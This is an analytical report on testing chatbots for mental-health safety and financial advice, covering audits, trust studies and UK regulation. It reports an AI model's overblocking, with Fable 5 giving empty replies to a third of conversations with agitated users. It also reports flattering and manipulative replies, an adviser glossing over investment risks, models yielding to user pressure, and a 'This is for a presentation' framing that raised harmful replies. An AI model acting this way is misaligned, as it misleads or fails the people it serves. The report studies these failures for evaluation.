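*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, first posted in January 2026) compared test results with real use of Ash, a mental health chatbot. Slingshot AI built Ash and employs four of the six authors, so the company was largely assessing its own product.

On two older benchmarks, Ash and all the general models tested did almost perfectly, so those tests can no longer show which systems are better. On a harder set of 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave harmful replies 6.2 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 52 percent for six general models. When the researchers added "This is for a presentation" to the prompts, Ash's rate rose to 12.3 percent. They ran every model without the safeguards of a finished product, so these figures don't describe what users of Ash or ChatGPT would have seen.

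The researchers then sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. A language model checked each one four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians reviewed conversations it had flagged that Ash's own safety classifier had missed, and confirmed risk in 80. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of these, and the three failures all involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

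The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.38 percent, or 3 in 800. But the 800 include 456 conversations that the classifier had caught and many in which clinicians found no risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, where safety depended on the chatbot's reply, the rate was almost 4 percent.

Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations to look for cases that both systems had missed. Six involved risk, and Ash had offered resources in all six. The paper concludes, using the rule of three, that Ash fails in at most 0.5 percent of all conversations. This is correct but not very reassuring, because only 1 percent of the sample involved risk, so a chatbot that never offered help would fail in only about 1 percent of conversations. Among conversations that do involve risk, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 percent.

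The study's main advantage over the simulations is its users' language. For example, a test writer would be unlikely to think of the code one person had invented, in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the person later used only the code, the classifier missed it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered resources.

The study can't show whether benchmarks exaggerate or understate danger, because its two halves measured different things. The benchmark counted harmful replies to blunt requests. The audit checked whether people at risk received crisis resources, but a reply can include those resources and still be harmful. Outsiders can't recheck the audit because the transcripts are private, for good reason.

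### Why ratings and time spent can mislead

Serious failures are too rare to noticeably affect an average rating. Suppose an update makes an agent more agreeable, and its average rating over a million conversations rises from 4.2 to 4.4 stars. Harmful replies also rise, from 100 to 300. Even if all 200 additional users who received harmful replies gave one star instead of five, the average would fall by only 0.0008. Some would still give five, since flattering replies tend to get higher ratings. Time spent is an even worse measure, because manipulative replies to users who say goodbye directly increase it.

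Ratings of empathy and fluency have a similar weakness. In Suhas and colleagues' simulated therapy sessions, the four models scored between 0.91 and 1 for acknowledging what the client had said, but three of them scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness in the most severe cases. There were few such cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the two scores clearly measure different things. Operators can keep using ratings to learn whether people like an agent, as long as higher ratings can't override a failed safety test.

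### Releasing in stages and watching real use

A staged release limits how many people meet a failure that the tests missed. The table gives one possible plan for Pip.

| Stage | Users | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Staff and teachers posing as pupils | Pip meets every written limit, and the crisis hand-off reaches a person each time |
| Pilot | 200 pupils, with a trained person on duty | Reviewers have read every conversation and found no serious failure |
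| Limited release | 5 percent of pupils, for at least 30,000 conversations | Serious failures stay below the limit in flagged and random samples |
| Full release | Everyone | Monthly reviews continue, with new tests after every change |

The figure of 30,000 conversations comes from the rule of three. If one conversation in 100 involves distress, the company will see about 300 such conversations. Even if Pip handles all 300 well, its failure rate with distressed pupils could still be as high as 1 percent. The company should tell pupils and parents about the reviews and remove names before anyone reads the transcripts.

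Reviewers need a manageable workload as well as a random sample and the flagged conversations. Slingshot first sent clinicians any conversation that its judge had flagged in at least one of four readings, then raised the threshold to three because the clinicians couldn't keep up. It had some evidence that this was safe, because clinicians had found no case among 318 conversations flagged once or twice where someone at risk received no resources. An operator that raises its threshold without such a check may miss failures that its reviewers would have caught.

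An update to the underlying model calls for new tests, even if it looks like an improvement. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6 percent and its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 69.4 percent. But Fable 5 had given an empty final reply in 7.5 percent of attempts, which counted as zero. On the tasks that both versions answered, the newer one scored slightly lower, at 72.6 percent against 74.9. The blocking was also poorly targeted, affecting 34 percent of attempts at conversations with increasingly agitated users and under 1 percent of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the block came from the model's provider or from the service they used to reach it, which is a good reason to test an agent through the same route its users take.

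When something goes wrong, the operator must first stop it from affecting anyone else by switching off a feature or returning to the previous version. One person on duty needs the authority to do this without a meeting. OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update. Returning to an earlier version isn't always possible, because suppliers retire old models. Several models disappeared from the service Rein and colleagues were using before their study was finished. Pip's company should therefore keep a plain fallback, such as a page of worked examples and a link to a tutor.

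Someone should then contact the affected pupil, if the company can identify them, and save the transcript before its scheduled deletion. Engineers search for similar conversations and turn the failure into a permanent test, using varied wording to check that the fix covers more than one sentence. The company also decides who else must know, such as parents, schools or regulators. Rehearsing these steps before launch will show whether the phone numbers work.

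### What a public trust rating would need to measure

Most users can't run any of these tests, so a public rating could help them choose an agent. *Personalized Chatbot Trustworthiness Ratings* (Srivastava, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) describes a rating system that an outsider could use without access to a chatbot's code or training data. Software checks for bias, abusive language, leaks of private information and needlessly complex language, and rates each risk low, medium or high. The system combines the four ratings according to the user's priorities, then checks whether the result changes with different models, data or users.

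Their own example shows the danger of combining them. Bias is low, abusive language and complexity are medium, and information leakage is high. For a user who ranks the risks in the order bias, abusive language, complexity and leakage, the weights are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Low and medium then tie with three points each, and the cautious tie-break gives a final rating of medium. The high risk of leaking private information doesn't affect the rating because its weight is 0. A minimum standard for each serious risk would prevent this, and users could still apply their priorities to the chatbots that pass.

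The checkers also made mistakes. One gave "Hi Chip, hoe do I setup Lotus notes?" an abuse score of 0.5 out of 1, apparently because "how" was mistyped as "hoe". None of the four checks covers whether answers are true, an omission that matters more now that chatbots answer questions on almost anything.

A useful rating today would report how often the agent is wrong and how often users accept its wrong answers. It would cover crises, manipulation and privacy in conversations long enough for safeguards to weaken, with separate results for groups such as teenagers. Each figure would need a margin of error, the number of conversations it is based on, and the version and date tested. The tester should test the finished product and keep some questions secret, as DistressBench does with half its tasks, so developers can't train for them.

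Who does the rating also matters. Spring Health developed and validated VERA-MH, and Slingshot audited its own agent, Ash. Their expertise and access to data are valuable, but users have reason to want a tester that has no product to sell. Bentley and colleagues themselves warn against treating VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification. An independent body could run the tests, publish its methods and require operators to report serious incidents, providing information that laboratory tests cannot. It would have to withdraw a rating when the agent changed, which for some agents is every few weeks.

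## Whether findings about trust hold for chatbots in finance

Studies of financial chatbots can test the earlier findings about trust more strictly, because researchers can observe what people do with their money as well as ask how they feel about the adviser. Users of financial advice also get little of the feedback that helped people resist a bad assistant in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Someone who buys an unsuitable fund may not find out for ten years, and may then blame the market rather than the advice.

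### Emma and XRO23

In *Simulating the Effects of Social Presence on Trust*, Ng, Coopamootoo and colleagues (2020) asked 410 people in the UK to imagine a chatbot from a bank they regularly used. It would study their spending, work out what they could afford to save and set the money aside. Of the 410, 191 read about a bot called XRO23. The other 219 read about Emma, which did the same job but was also polite, used the customer's preferred name, responded to feelings and offered encouragement. Both bots were described as secure, accurate and easy to use.

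Emma gave people a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of dealing with a person, than XRO23 did. The median score was 16 for Emma and 10 for XRO23, on a scale from 5 to 35. But the two groups did not differ significantly in trust or concern about privacy.

People also said which of nine pieces of information they would give the bot and which of 12 tasks they would let it automate. More people would give their account number, sort code (which identifies a UK bank branch) and details of their payments to XRO23 than to Emma. They were more comfortable with XRO23 reporting a lost card, but preferred Emma for savings recommendations and linking to their bank account.

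With 21 separate tests at the usual 5 percent level, about one would come out significant even if the two bots had identical effects. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0056 for the nine pieces of information and 0.0042 for the 12 tasks. The results for account number and sort code remain significant, since both have p-values below 0.001. The result for payments (0.018) and all three results for automation (0.024, 0.042 and 0.042) do not. Even before correction, the results were hard to reconcile, because people seemed less willing to tell Emma their account number but more willing to link the account itself.

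The surviving preference for XRO23 is the opposite of what Ng and colleagues expected, but it is hard to say what caused it because Emma combined a human name, manners, personal touches and a claim to understand feelings. Any of these could have put people off, as could one of its sample lines, "Don't be sad, you didn't have better options". The claim about feelings didn't convince most people in the Emma group, whose median agreement that the bot could understand what people think and feel was 3 out of 7.

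Participants didn't use either bot, so they couldn't see a bot make a mistake or recover from one. The description had already told them that the bot was accurate and came from a reputable bank. Human-like features may therefore have added little to their trust.

### Why perceived human-likeness still goes with trust

Among all 410 people, those who sensed more social presence also tended to trust the bot more. Social presence accounted for 18.3 percent of the variation in trust, a correlation of about 0.43. From this figure alone, a bank might conclude that it should make its bot more human.

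In Ng and colleagues' regression, each extra point of social presence was associated with 0.348 extra points of trust. If presence caused the trust, Emma's six-point lead in social presence should have raised trust by about two points on a scale from 5 to 35, but trust did not differ significantly in the experiment.

One likely reason is that some people like chatbots more than others do. An enthusiast might score any bot high on both presence and trust, while a sceptic might score any bot low on both. Giving the bot a human name could then raise both people's presence scores by a few points without changing their trust, and the correlation would remain. The questions also overlap, since one of the presence questions was whether the bot would feel like a source of comfort. Emma may also have gained some trust by seeming warm and lost as much by seeming unprofessional.

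The same pattern appeared in a larger experiment where people did use a bot. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a simulated adviser how to invest their savings. The experiment tested all eight combinations of picture (a human photo or a computer), name (David or a bot number) and writing style (friendly or procedural). The friendly writing raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points out of 7 and the photo by 0.20, while the name had no effect.

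None of these features significantly changed trust in the adviser's competence (cognitive trust) or goodwill (affective trust). Yet people who saw the adviser as more human-like trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. From these correlations, Reani and colleagues conclude that human-likeness lowers people's sense of risk by increasing trust, but the randomised part of their experiment doesn't support this. However, the features changed perceived human-likeness so little that the experiment could have missed a small effect on trust.

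### When a chat changes what people buy

A robo-adviser is a program that gives investment advice, usually after asking about the customer's goals and tolerance for risk. Hildebrand and Bergner (2020), in *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*, asked active private investors the same questions in either a static form or a chat. The chats in the table also included emoji and short acknowledgements such as "Great, thanks!"

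| People | Measure | Form | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 307 | Affective trust, out of 7 | 3.27 | 4.37 |
| 309 | Share of 100,000 virtual coins invested | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| 154 | Accepted a portfolio that contradicted their risk profile | 40.0% | 73.4% |
| 259, half of whom saw a disclaimer | Share put in actively managed funds, without the disclaimer | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| | The same share, with the disclaimer | 32.5% | 39.7% |

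In the third experiment, the adviser deliberately gave cautious people a portfolio heavy in shares and gave people who liked risk a safe one. People who had chatted were much more likely to accept either kind of unsuitable portfolio. This is strong evidence that a chat can lead people to accept bad advice. But nobody in the experiment received a suitable portfolio, so it can't show whether the chat made people worse at judging portfolios or more willing to accept any portfolio.

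The fourth experiment tested advice that suited the company. People learned that an ideal portfolio would have 30 percent in actively managed funds, and then the adviser suggested a higher share, which meant higher annual fees. Suppose active funds charge 0.8 percentage points more than passive ones. On a £50,000 portfolio, the extra 11 percentage points people put in active funds after a chat would cost the customer £44 a year, and a bank with a million such customers would collect £44 million. The disclaimer that the system might serve the company's interests made no significant difference.

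The questions about affective trust included whether the adviser had been warm and caring, which partly describes the emoji. The results for money don't have this weakness, although the stakes were low. In the investment game, for example, one person chosen at random received 1 percent of any gain. The chat also took nearly twice as long as the form (288 seconds versus 162), and some people may have assumed a longer interview produced better advice.

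These results conflict with those for Emma less than they seem to. The Emma study compared two chatbots, Emma and XRO23, whereas Hildebrand and Bergner compared a chatbot with a form, so the back-and-forth of a conversation may matter more than a human manner. In their first experiment, a plain chat without emoji or acknowledgements raised affective trust from 3.27 to 3.90, more than half of the total increase. Adding emoji and acknowledgements produced the rest.

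### Advisers with names and faces

Making a robo-adviser more social can also discourage people from using it. Back, Morana and Spann (2023), in *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, studied the disposition effect, investors' habit of selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. They measured it as the proportion of available gains that investors sold minus the proportion of available losses that they sold. In their first experiment, access to a robo-adviser lowered this figure from 0.06 to −0.07, mainly because people became more willing to sell at a loss.

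The second experiment compared two robo-advisers that gave identical advice over ten rounds of trading. One was called Charles, had a picture and answered typed questions. The other was a button marked "Recommendation". People asked Charles for advice 3.1 times on average and pressed the button 5.5 times. Nearly 30 percent never asked Charles, compared with 12.5 percent who never pressed the button.

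Back and colleagues suggest that asking a human-like adviser for help feels more like admitting dependence. A simpler explanation is that typing takes more effort than clicking. They reply that people sent Charles about as many messages as others made clicks, but some of those messages were small talk, so this doesn't settle it. The consequences were small. The disposition effect was only slightly stronger with Charles, and the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, which most researchers would not accept. People earned almost the same amount with either adviser. When both advisers sent their advice automatically, selling behaviour hardly differed.

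Trust did not differ significantly between Charles and the button, so a trust survey would not have shown the drop in requests. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) offered people up to €100,000 to place with a plain bot, a certified bot, a bot mathematically proven correct, or a human. Its title raises a similar possibility, that such proof may be irrelevant to stated trust but decisive for how people invest.

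Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people follow a humanised adviser. In *The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments*, investors were more likely to follow a robo-adviser with fewer human characteristics, while the opposite was true of human advisers. But PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes an experiment with 298 people in relationships, in which a robo-adviser called Alex earned significantly more trust than one without a name. People accepted advice from Alex as readily as advice from their romantic partner.

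A name raised trust in one experiment but did not even make the adviser seem more human in another. These mixed results fit the small and varied effects of human-like cues outside finance. A bank that tests a persona should record how often customers ask for advice and what they do with it, as well as what they say about trust.

### How well an adviser learns what a client wants

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that had to work out a client's needs in open conversation, which none of the experiments above did. They tested it with 64 people from a university and included 60 of them in the analysis. The model was Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

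Each participant played an investor from a story of 150 to 200 words, which implied three preferences without listing them. A cautious investor, for instance, might want established companies and regular dividends. The adviser asked questions until it judged that it knew enough, and a model then summarised the investor's preferences. The researchers scored the summaries with this formula:

elicitation accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σ |*Lⱼ* ∩ *P*| / |*P*|

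Here *P* is the set of preferences in the story, *Lⱼ* is the set recorded in conversation *j*, and *n* is the number of conversations. The fraction is the share of the true preferences that the adviser captured, and the formula averages this share over all conversations. If half of the conversations captured all three preferences and half captured only one, accuracy would be (1 + 1/3)/2, or 0.67. Guessing would score about 0.5.

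| Investor in the story | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Wants growth, especially in healthcare | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Wants a steady income | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Takes risks on undervalued companies | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The expert had only three conversations per story, so a single missed preference lowered the score by 0.11. Still, the gap for the risk-taking investor is large. Some participants confused growth stocks, whose profits investors expect to rise quickly, with value stocks, which look cheap. Others contradicted themselves, which a human adviser can notice and ask about. The model also sometimes recorded preferences they had never expressed.

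### What the rank correlations mean

After the first conversation, participants discussed four companies with the adviser, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they would like to invest in each. A financial expert had already set the correct ranking by counting how many of the investor's three preferences each company met, so it reflected suitability for the investor, not necessarily profitability.

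Takayanagi and colleagues compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *m* is the number of companies. With four companies this becomes 1 − Σ*d*²/10. The table applies it to three invented participants.

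| Company | Expert's rank | First participant | Second participant | Third participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Σ*d*² | | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| ρ | | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

In the experiment, 29 people used one adviser that knew nothing about their preferences and another that had the summary from the first conversation. The average correlation was 0.11 without personalisation and 0.31 with it. It was 0.48 when the adviser had captured more than half of the person's preferences and −0.23 when it had not. So even people whose preferences the adviser had mostly captured ranked the companies only a little better than the first participant in the table, who puts the best company third.

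The score of 0.11 is close to what guessing would produce. People who rank four companies at random score 0 on average, but the average for a group of 29 would often be about 0.11 away from 0 by chance. The improvement to 0.48 was statistically significant.

The negative figure is weak evidence for its most alarming interpretation, that a poorly informed adviser steers people towards the wrong investments. The reported averages imply that only about seven of the 29 people had such an adviser. If seven people ranked at random, their average would be at least 0.23 above or below zero about three times in ten. The researchers also did not choose whose preferences the adviser would misunderstand, and people who confuse growth with value stocks are likely both to give the adviser bad information and to misjudge the companies. A stronger test would give randomly chosen people a deliberately wrong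 summary.

The participants' opinions of the two advisers are more worrying, because people who can't tell whether an adviser knows what they want have little chance of noticing when it has misunderstood them. On average, participants gave the adviser without their preferences 5.76 out of 7 for understanding their needs, and the personalised one 5.72. Emotional trust was 5.10 and 5.24, and neither difference was significant. The personalised adviser scored significantly higher only for providing financial knowledge, with 5.97 compared to 5.52.

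### Whether people preferred the worse adviser

The other 31 people compared two personalised advisers with different personalities. One was extroverted, agreeable and open, and low in conscientiousness and anxiety. The other, which the researchers called conscientious, had the opposite traits. Takayanagi and colleagues report that people preferred the extroverted adviser, were more satisfied with it and trusted it more emotionally, although its advice was worse. The table shows how well their results support each part of this claim.

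| Measure | Conscientious | Extroverted | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the expert | 0.26 | 0.12 | Not reported |
| Willingness to use the adviser | 4.89 | 5.46 | 0.005 |
| Overall satisfaction | 5.27 | 5.58 | 0.179 |
| Trust in competence | 5.96 | 6.08 | 0.538 |
| Emotional trust, everyone | 5.04 | 5.15 | 0.600 |
| Emotional trust, where both advisers captured the preferences | 4.71 | 5.24 | 0.034 |

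The finding on willingness to use the extroverted adviser has the best support. Its p-value is below the Bonferroni threshold for seven questions, which is about 0.007. The evidence for a difference in emotional trust is much weaker. That difference appeared only in a subset of participants, and the averages imply that the subset had 17 people. It totals nine points across 17 questionnaires, so it could have disappeared if a few people had chosen a different number. The difference in satisfaction was not significant.

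It is also uncertain whether the extroverted adviser gave worse advice. No significance test compares 0.12 with 0.26, and with 31 people ranking four companies each, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The advisers' messages are better evidence. The extroverted adviser used significantly more positive words and significantly fewer negative and uncertain ones. The researchers read the conversations and found that it emphasized companies' strengths and passed over serious drawbacks. Some participants saw the conscientious adviser as less confident, which might be appropriate when discussing a risky share.

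The personalities also combined several traits, so an operator can't tell from this experiment whether cheerfulness itself was the problem. A cheerful adviser could still have instructions to name the main risk of every investment.

### What stronger models change

Llama-3.1 8B is far weaker than the models people now use, but there appears to be no direct replication with a current model. A stronger model would probably invent fewer preferences and notice more contradictions, but it might still accept a client's mistaken account of what they want.

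*The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested how language models on financial tasks respond to pressure from users. Performance fell only slightly or moderately when a user disputed a correct answer, but it fell substantially when the model received personal information that pointed away from the correct answer. Developers who test a financial chatbot only by disputing its answers could therefore miss the larger problem, which is how it responds to information in a client's profile.

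This may also explain why newer models can look impressive in other tests. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports, according to its title, that models beat humans both at detecting fraud and at resisting pressure from motivated investors. But a model can recognise a fraud without knowing whether a particular client can afford to lose money. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites research in which models' recommendations mostly followed established financial principles but were less reliable on details that depended on a household's circumstances.

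The profile can be unreliable even when nobody is confused. People often answer the same question about risk differently on another day, and *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) audits how such repeated answers affect the advice given by current models, including Claude. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) also treats the quality of answers as depending partly on the questions people ask. An adviser could make the profile more reliable by reading its summary back to the client and asking about anything that doesn't fit, such as a wish for high growth with no losses.

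Style still affects how people judge advice, even with better models. Kapadia and colleagues had 285 American adults judge advice on eight decisions, such as whether to pay off a debt. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant wrote a neutral version of each answer, and the researchers rewrote it in the styles of a financial planner and an online forum without changing the recommendation. Participants rated the planner's style 0.33 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for clarity, reasoning and fit, and had fewer concerns about safety. They also rated the forum's style better than the neutral one on these measures, but thought its source was less knowledgeable.

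The source's label mattered less than its style. Calling the source an expert made it seem more knowledgeable, while calling it an AI made no significant difference. People also preferred the planner's style when they saw all three versions side by side. This suggests that a professional manner helps a financial chatbot more than a chatty manner does, which fits the preference for XRO23. But all the advice was sound, so the experiment can't show whether the same style would make bad advice more convincing.

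A proper replication of the personality experiment would need many more people. If their rankings of four companies varied as much as random rankings do, the study would need about 270 people, each using both advisers, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.14. If each person ranked ten companies, about 90 people would be enough, because chance affects a longer ranking less. The researchers could also give both advisers a correct client profile, so that any difference in the rankings came from personality and not from a misunderstanding earlier in the conversation.

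## Designing and judging a financial chatbot

A financial chatbot can give accurate advice and still cost its user money if it doesn't ask about the user's circumstances. Suppose someone asks where to invest £3,000 and doesn't mention owing £3,000 on a credit card that charges 24 percent a year. A savings account paying 4 percent would earn £120 over the year, while the debt would cost £720 if the balance stayed the same. If the user acted on a correct answer about savings accounts, they would end the year £600 worse off than if they had paid off the card.

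Shares are unlikely to solve the problem. An investment would have to return 24 percent after fees and tax to match repaying the card, and at 8 percent the user would be £480 worse off. The chatbot needs to ask about debts before it recommends anything.

### Sorting the request

Requests about money need different safeguards depending on what the user wants. The table uses categories common in the UK, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms.

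| Request | Example | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "What is an index fund?" | Explains it, with a dated source |
| Guidance | "What can people do with spare savings?" | Sets out the options and their costs without recommending one |
| Regulated advice | "Which fund should I buy?" | Recommends one only if the operator has permission and the fund suits the user, and otherwise refers the user to an authorised adviser |
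| Transaction | "Put £3,000 in that fund." | Shows the details and asks for consent before acting |

A conversation can move from the first row to the last in four messages, so the chatbot has to classify each message as it arrives. The classification has failed if reviewers find product recommendations in conversations that the system classified as information.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) notes that questions about the boundary between guidance and advice arise for debt, savings, pensions and mortgages as well as investments. A firm should therefore check whether it needs permission before its chatbot tells people to repay a card. Showing the user both interest costs and letting them decide is safer. It is also more useful than replying "I can't give financial advice", after which the user may buy the fund.

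### Finding the facts that change the answer

A financial chatbot should ask only about facts that could change its answer, because asking for a complete financial history would drive most people away. For the £3,000, it should ask what the user owes and at what interest rate, whether any payment is overdue, whether they could cover an unexpected bill, and when they will need the money.

If *A* is the amount, *d* the interest rate on the debt and *s* the return on savings after tax, then

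yearly gain from repaying instead of saving = *A* × (*d* − *s*).

With the figures above, and ignoring tax, this is £3,000 × (0.24 − 0.04), or £600. The next table shows how one more fact can change the answer.

| What the user adds | Better answer | Gain over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Repay the card | £600 compared with saving |
| The card charges 0 percent for the next year | Save the money, make the minimum payments and clear the card before the offer ends | Up to £120 compared with repaying now |
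| They have no money for emergencies | Consider keeping £500 and repaying £2,500 | £500 compared with saving it all |
| They are behind with the rent | Speak to a free debt adviser first | Depends on the risk of losing their home |

Keeping £500 back costs £100 a year. That may be worth paying, because the card company could reduce the user's credit limit and a landlord may not accept cards.

Before answering, the chatbot repeats the facts: "You owe £3,000 at 24 percent, nothing is overdue, and you have no other savings. Is that right?" This gives the user a chance to remember a 0 percent offer or a second card. The chatbot could then say, "Paying off the card would leave you about £600 better off after a year than putting the money in a 4 percent savings account. Keeping £500 for emergencies would reduce that by about £100."

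### Showing who profits and asking before acting

A bank that issued the card collects the £720 in interest, and a bank that sells the fund collects a fee. Neither has much financial reason to recommend repayment. A general disclaimer had no clear effect in Hildebrand and Bergner's experiment, so it seems worth testing a specific statement, such as "We issued this card, so we earn interest until you repay it." The operator should also check that commissions don't change the recommendations, as it would for advertising.

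Before moving money, the chatbot shows the amount, both accounts, the date, any fee and whether the user can reverse the payment. The user then confirms in the banking app, because "sounds good" in a chat is too ambiguous. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) describes firms automating routine actions that are easy to reverse and keeping stronger human controls over high-value ones. For most people, repaying £3,000 calls for the stronger controls, because getting the cash back would mean borrowing again.

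The chatbot hands the conversation to a person if the user asks for one, has missed payments, or seems to be following someone else's instructions. In the UK, it can also refer people with debts to StepChange, a charity that gives free advice. The person who takes over should see the facts the user has already confirmed, so that the user doesn't have to start again.

The operator keeps a record of those facts, the interest rates used and their date, the version of the chatbot, its answer and the user's consent. Freshfields also stress that firms need to be able to trace how an AI system reached a decision. The operator has to keep this record long enough to respond to a complaint, which may come years later, but doesn't need to keep the rest of the conversation that long.

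### Redress and the Air Canada case

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and later applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

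In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. It awarded the customer C$812.02, including interest and fees.

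The decision doesn't bind courts, even in Canada, and it concerned an airline's description of its own policy. A bank that misstates its own fees would be in a similar position. A general chatbot that recommends another company's fund is a harder case, because the chatbot's operator doesn't set the fund's terms and may have warned users not to rely on the chatbot.

A customer seeking redress from a regulated UK firm starts by complaining to the firm, which usually has eight weeks to reply. The customer can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The chatbot should explain this route whenever someone says that its answer cost them money, even if they don't use the word "complaint".

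### How often chatbots get money questions wrong

There are few published error rates for ordinary money questions, and most are for older systems. In late 2024, The College Investor, a personal finance website, checked Google's AI summaries for 100 financial searches and judged 43 percent misleading or inaccurate.

In 2025, Which?, a UK consumer organisation, asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Overall scores, which covered clarity and other qualities as well as accuracy, ranged from 55 percent for Meta AI to 71 percent for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64 percent. In one question, Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, a type of tax-free account, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the rules.

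Current models would probably do better, but an auditor who checks only individual facts would still miss the problem with the £3,000. The auditor can instead ask the same question once with each of the additional facts in the table above. A chatbot that recommends a savings account every time would be right only for the user with a 0 percent card, even if everything it said about savings accounts was true. The auditor should also leave the debt out of some tests and record whether the chatbot asks about it.

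Error rates are more useful when reported with the cost of the errors. If two chatbots each get five answers in 100 wrong, but one's errors cost users £10 each and the other's cost £600, the average loss per question is 50p for the first and £30 for the second. An operator could set a separate limit on errors that cost more than, say, £500.

### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change personal finance by 2030 and beyond. His report, published on 6 July 2026, includes an online survey of 5,026 UK adults with a current or savings account.

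Mills's summary says that around 26 percent of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. This figure is the share who agreed that such tools provide reliable financial information or advice, while 36 percent disagreed. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57 percent agreed. Among AI users, 75 percent trusted it to explain things clearly, but only 23 percent trusted it to avoid misleading information.

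Fewer people (40 percent) knew that they would have no formal recourse if a general chatbot gave them wrong advice. The rest either believed that protections existed or didn't know.

Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. Review the use of general chatbots for personal finance within three to six months, and decide whether the rules or guidance should change.
2. Coordinate more closely with other regulators, including on AI failures that affect many firms at once.
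3. Monitor how far firms let AI act on its own, and clarify how existing duties apply.
4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess models independently.
5. Lead work on how to identify AI agents, give them authority and assign liability for what they do.
6. Use AI in supervision to detect risks that no single firm can see.
7. Develop a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money.

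The first recommendation is the most urgent for people already using chatbots, and the seventh is the most unusual. A public service would have no product to sell, which would remove one conflict of interest, but it could still give a poor answer about the £3,000. It might also help people who can't afford an adviser. According to Mills, only 9 percent of consumers use traditional financial advice.

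### The FCA's response and the dispute over advice

The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA is including six of the seven recommendations in its current work. Rusu asked providers of general chatbots for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers but set no deadline. The FCA also published examples of good and poor practice, which add no new requirements, and reminded firms that they remain responsible for AI services they buy from others.

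The FCA had already ruled out new regulations specifically for AI. It relies on existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers, and a regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that three days after the speech, the FCA's head of consumer investments said the regulator would not advocate a change in the law.

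A survey released around the same time suggests that the disclaimers should tell users which protections they lack. The FCA questioned 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that 73 percent knew AI could be inaccurate, but 44 percent wrongly believed that its financial information was regulated, and 32 percent expected compensation from an official scheme if AI advice went wrong. Many of them would therefore learn more from "If this recommendation loses you money, you can't take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman" than from "AI can make mistakes", which most already knew.

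The harder dispute is whether general chatbots already give regulated advice. The FCA says they fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. In an opinion piece, *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the solicitor Fatchett (2026) argues that this position deserves serious scrutiny. Financial advisers have also warned that AI tools may be giving unregulated advice without consequences for the companies that run them, according to mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers*.

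The critics' best argument is that UK regulation is based on activities. As Mills puts it, the FCA can regulate an activity whether the business doing it is a bank, a technology firm or a dentist. A chatbot that asks about someone's savings and then tells them to buy a particular fund is doing much of what an adviser does, whatever its maker built it for.

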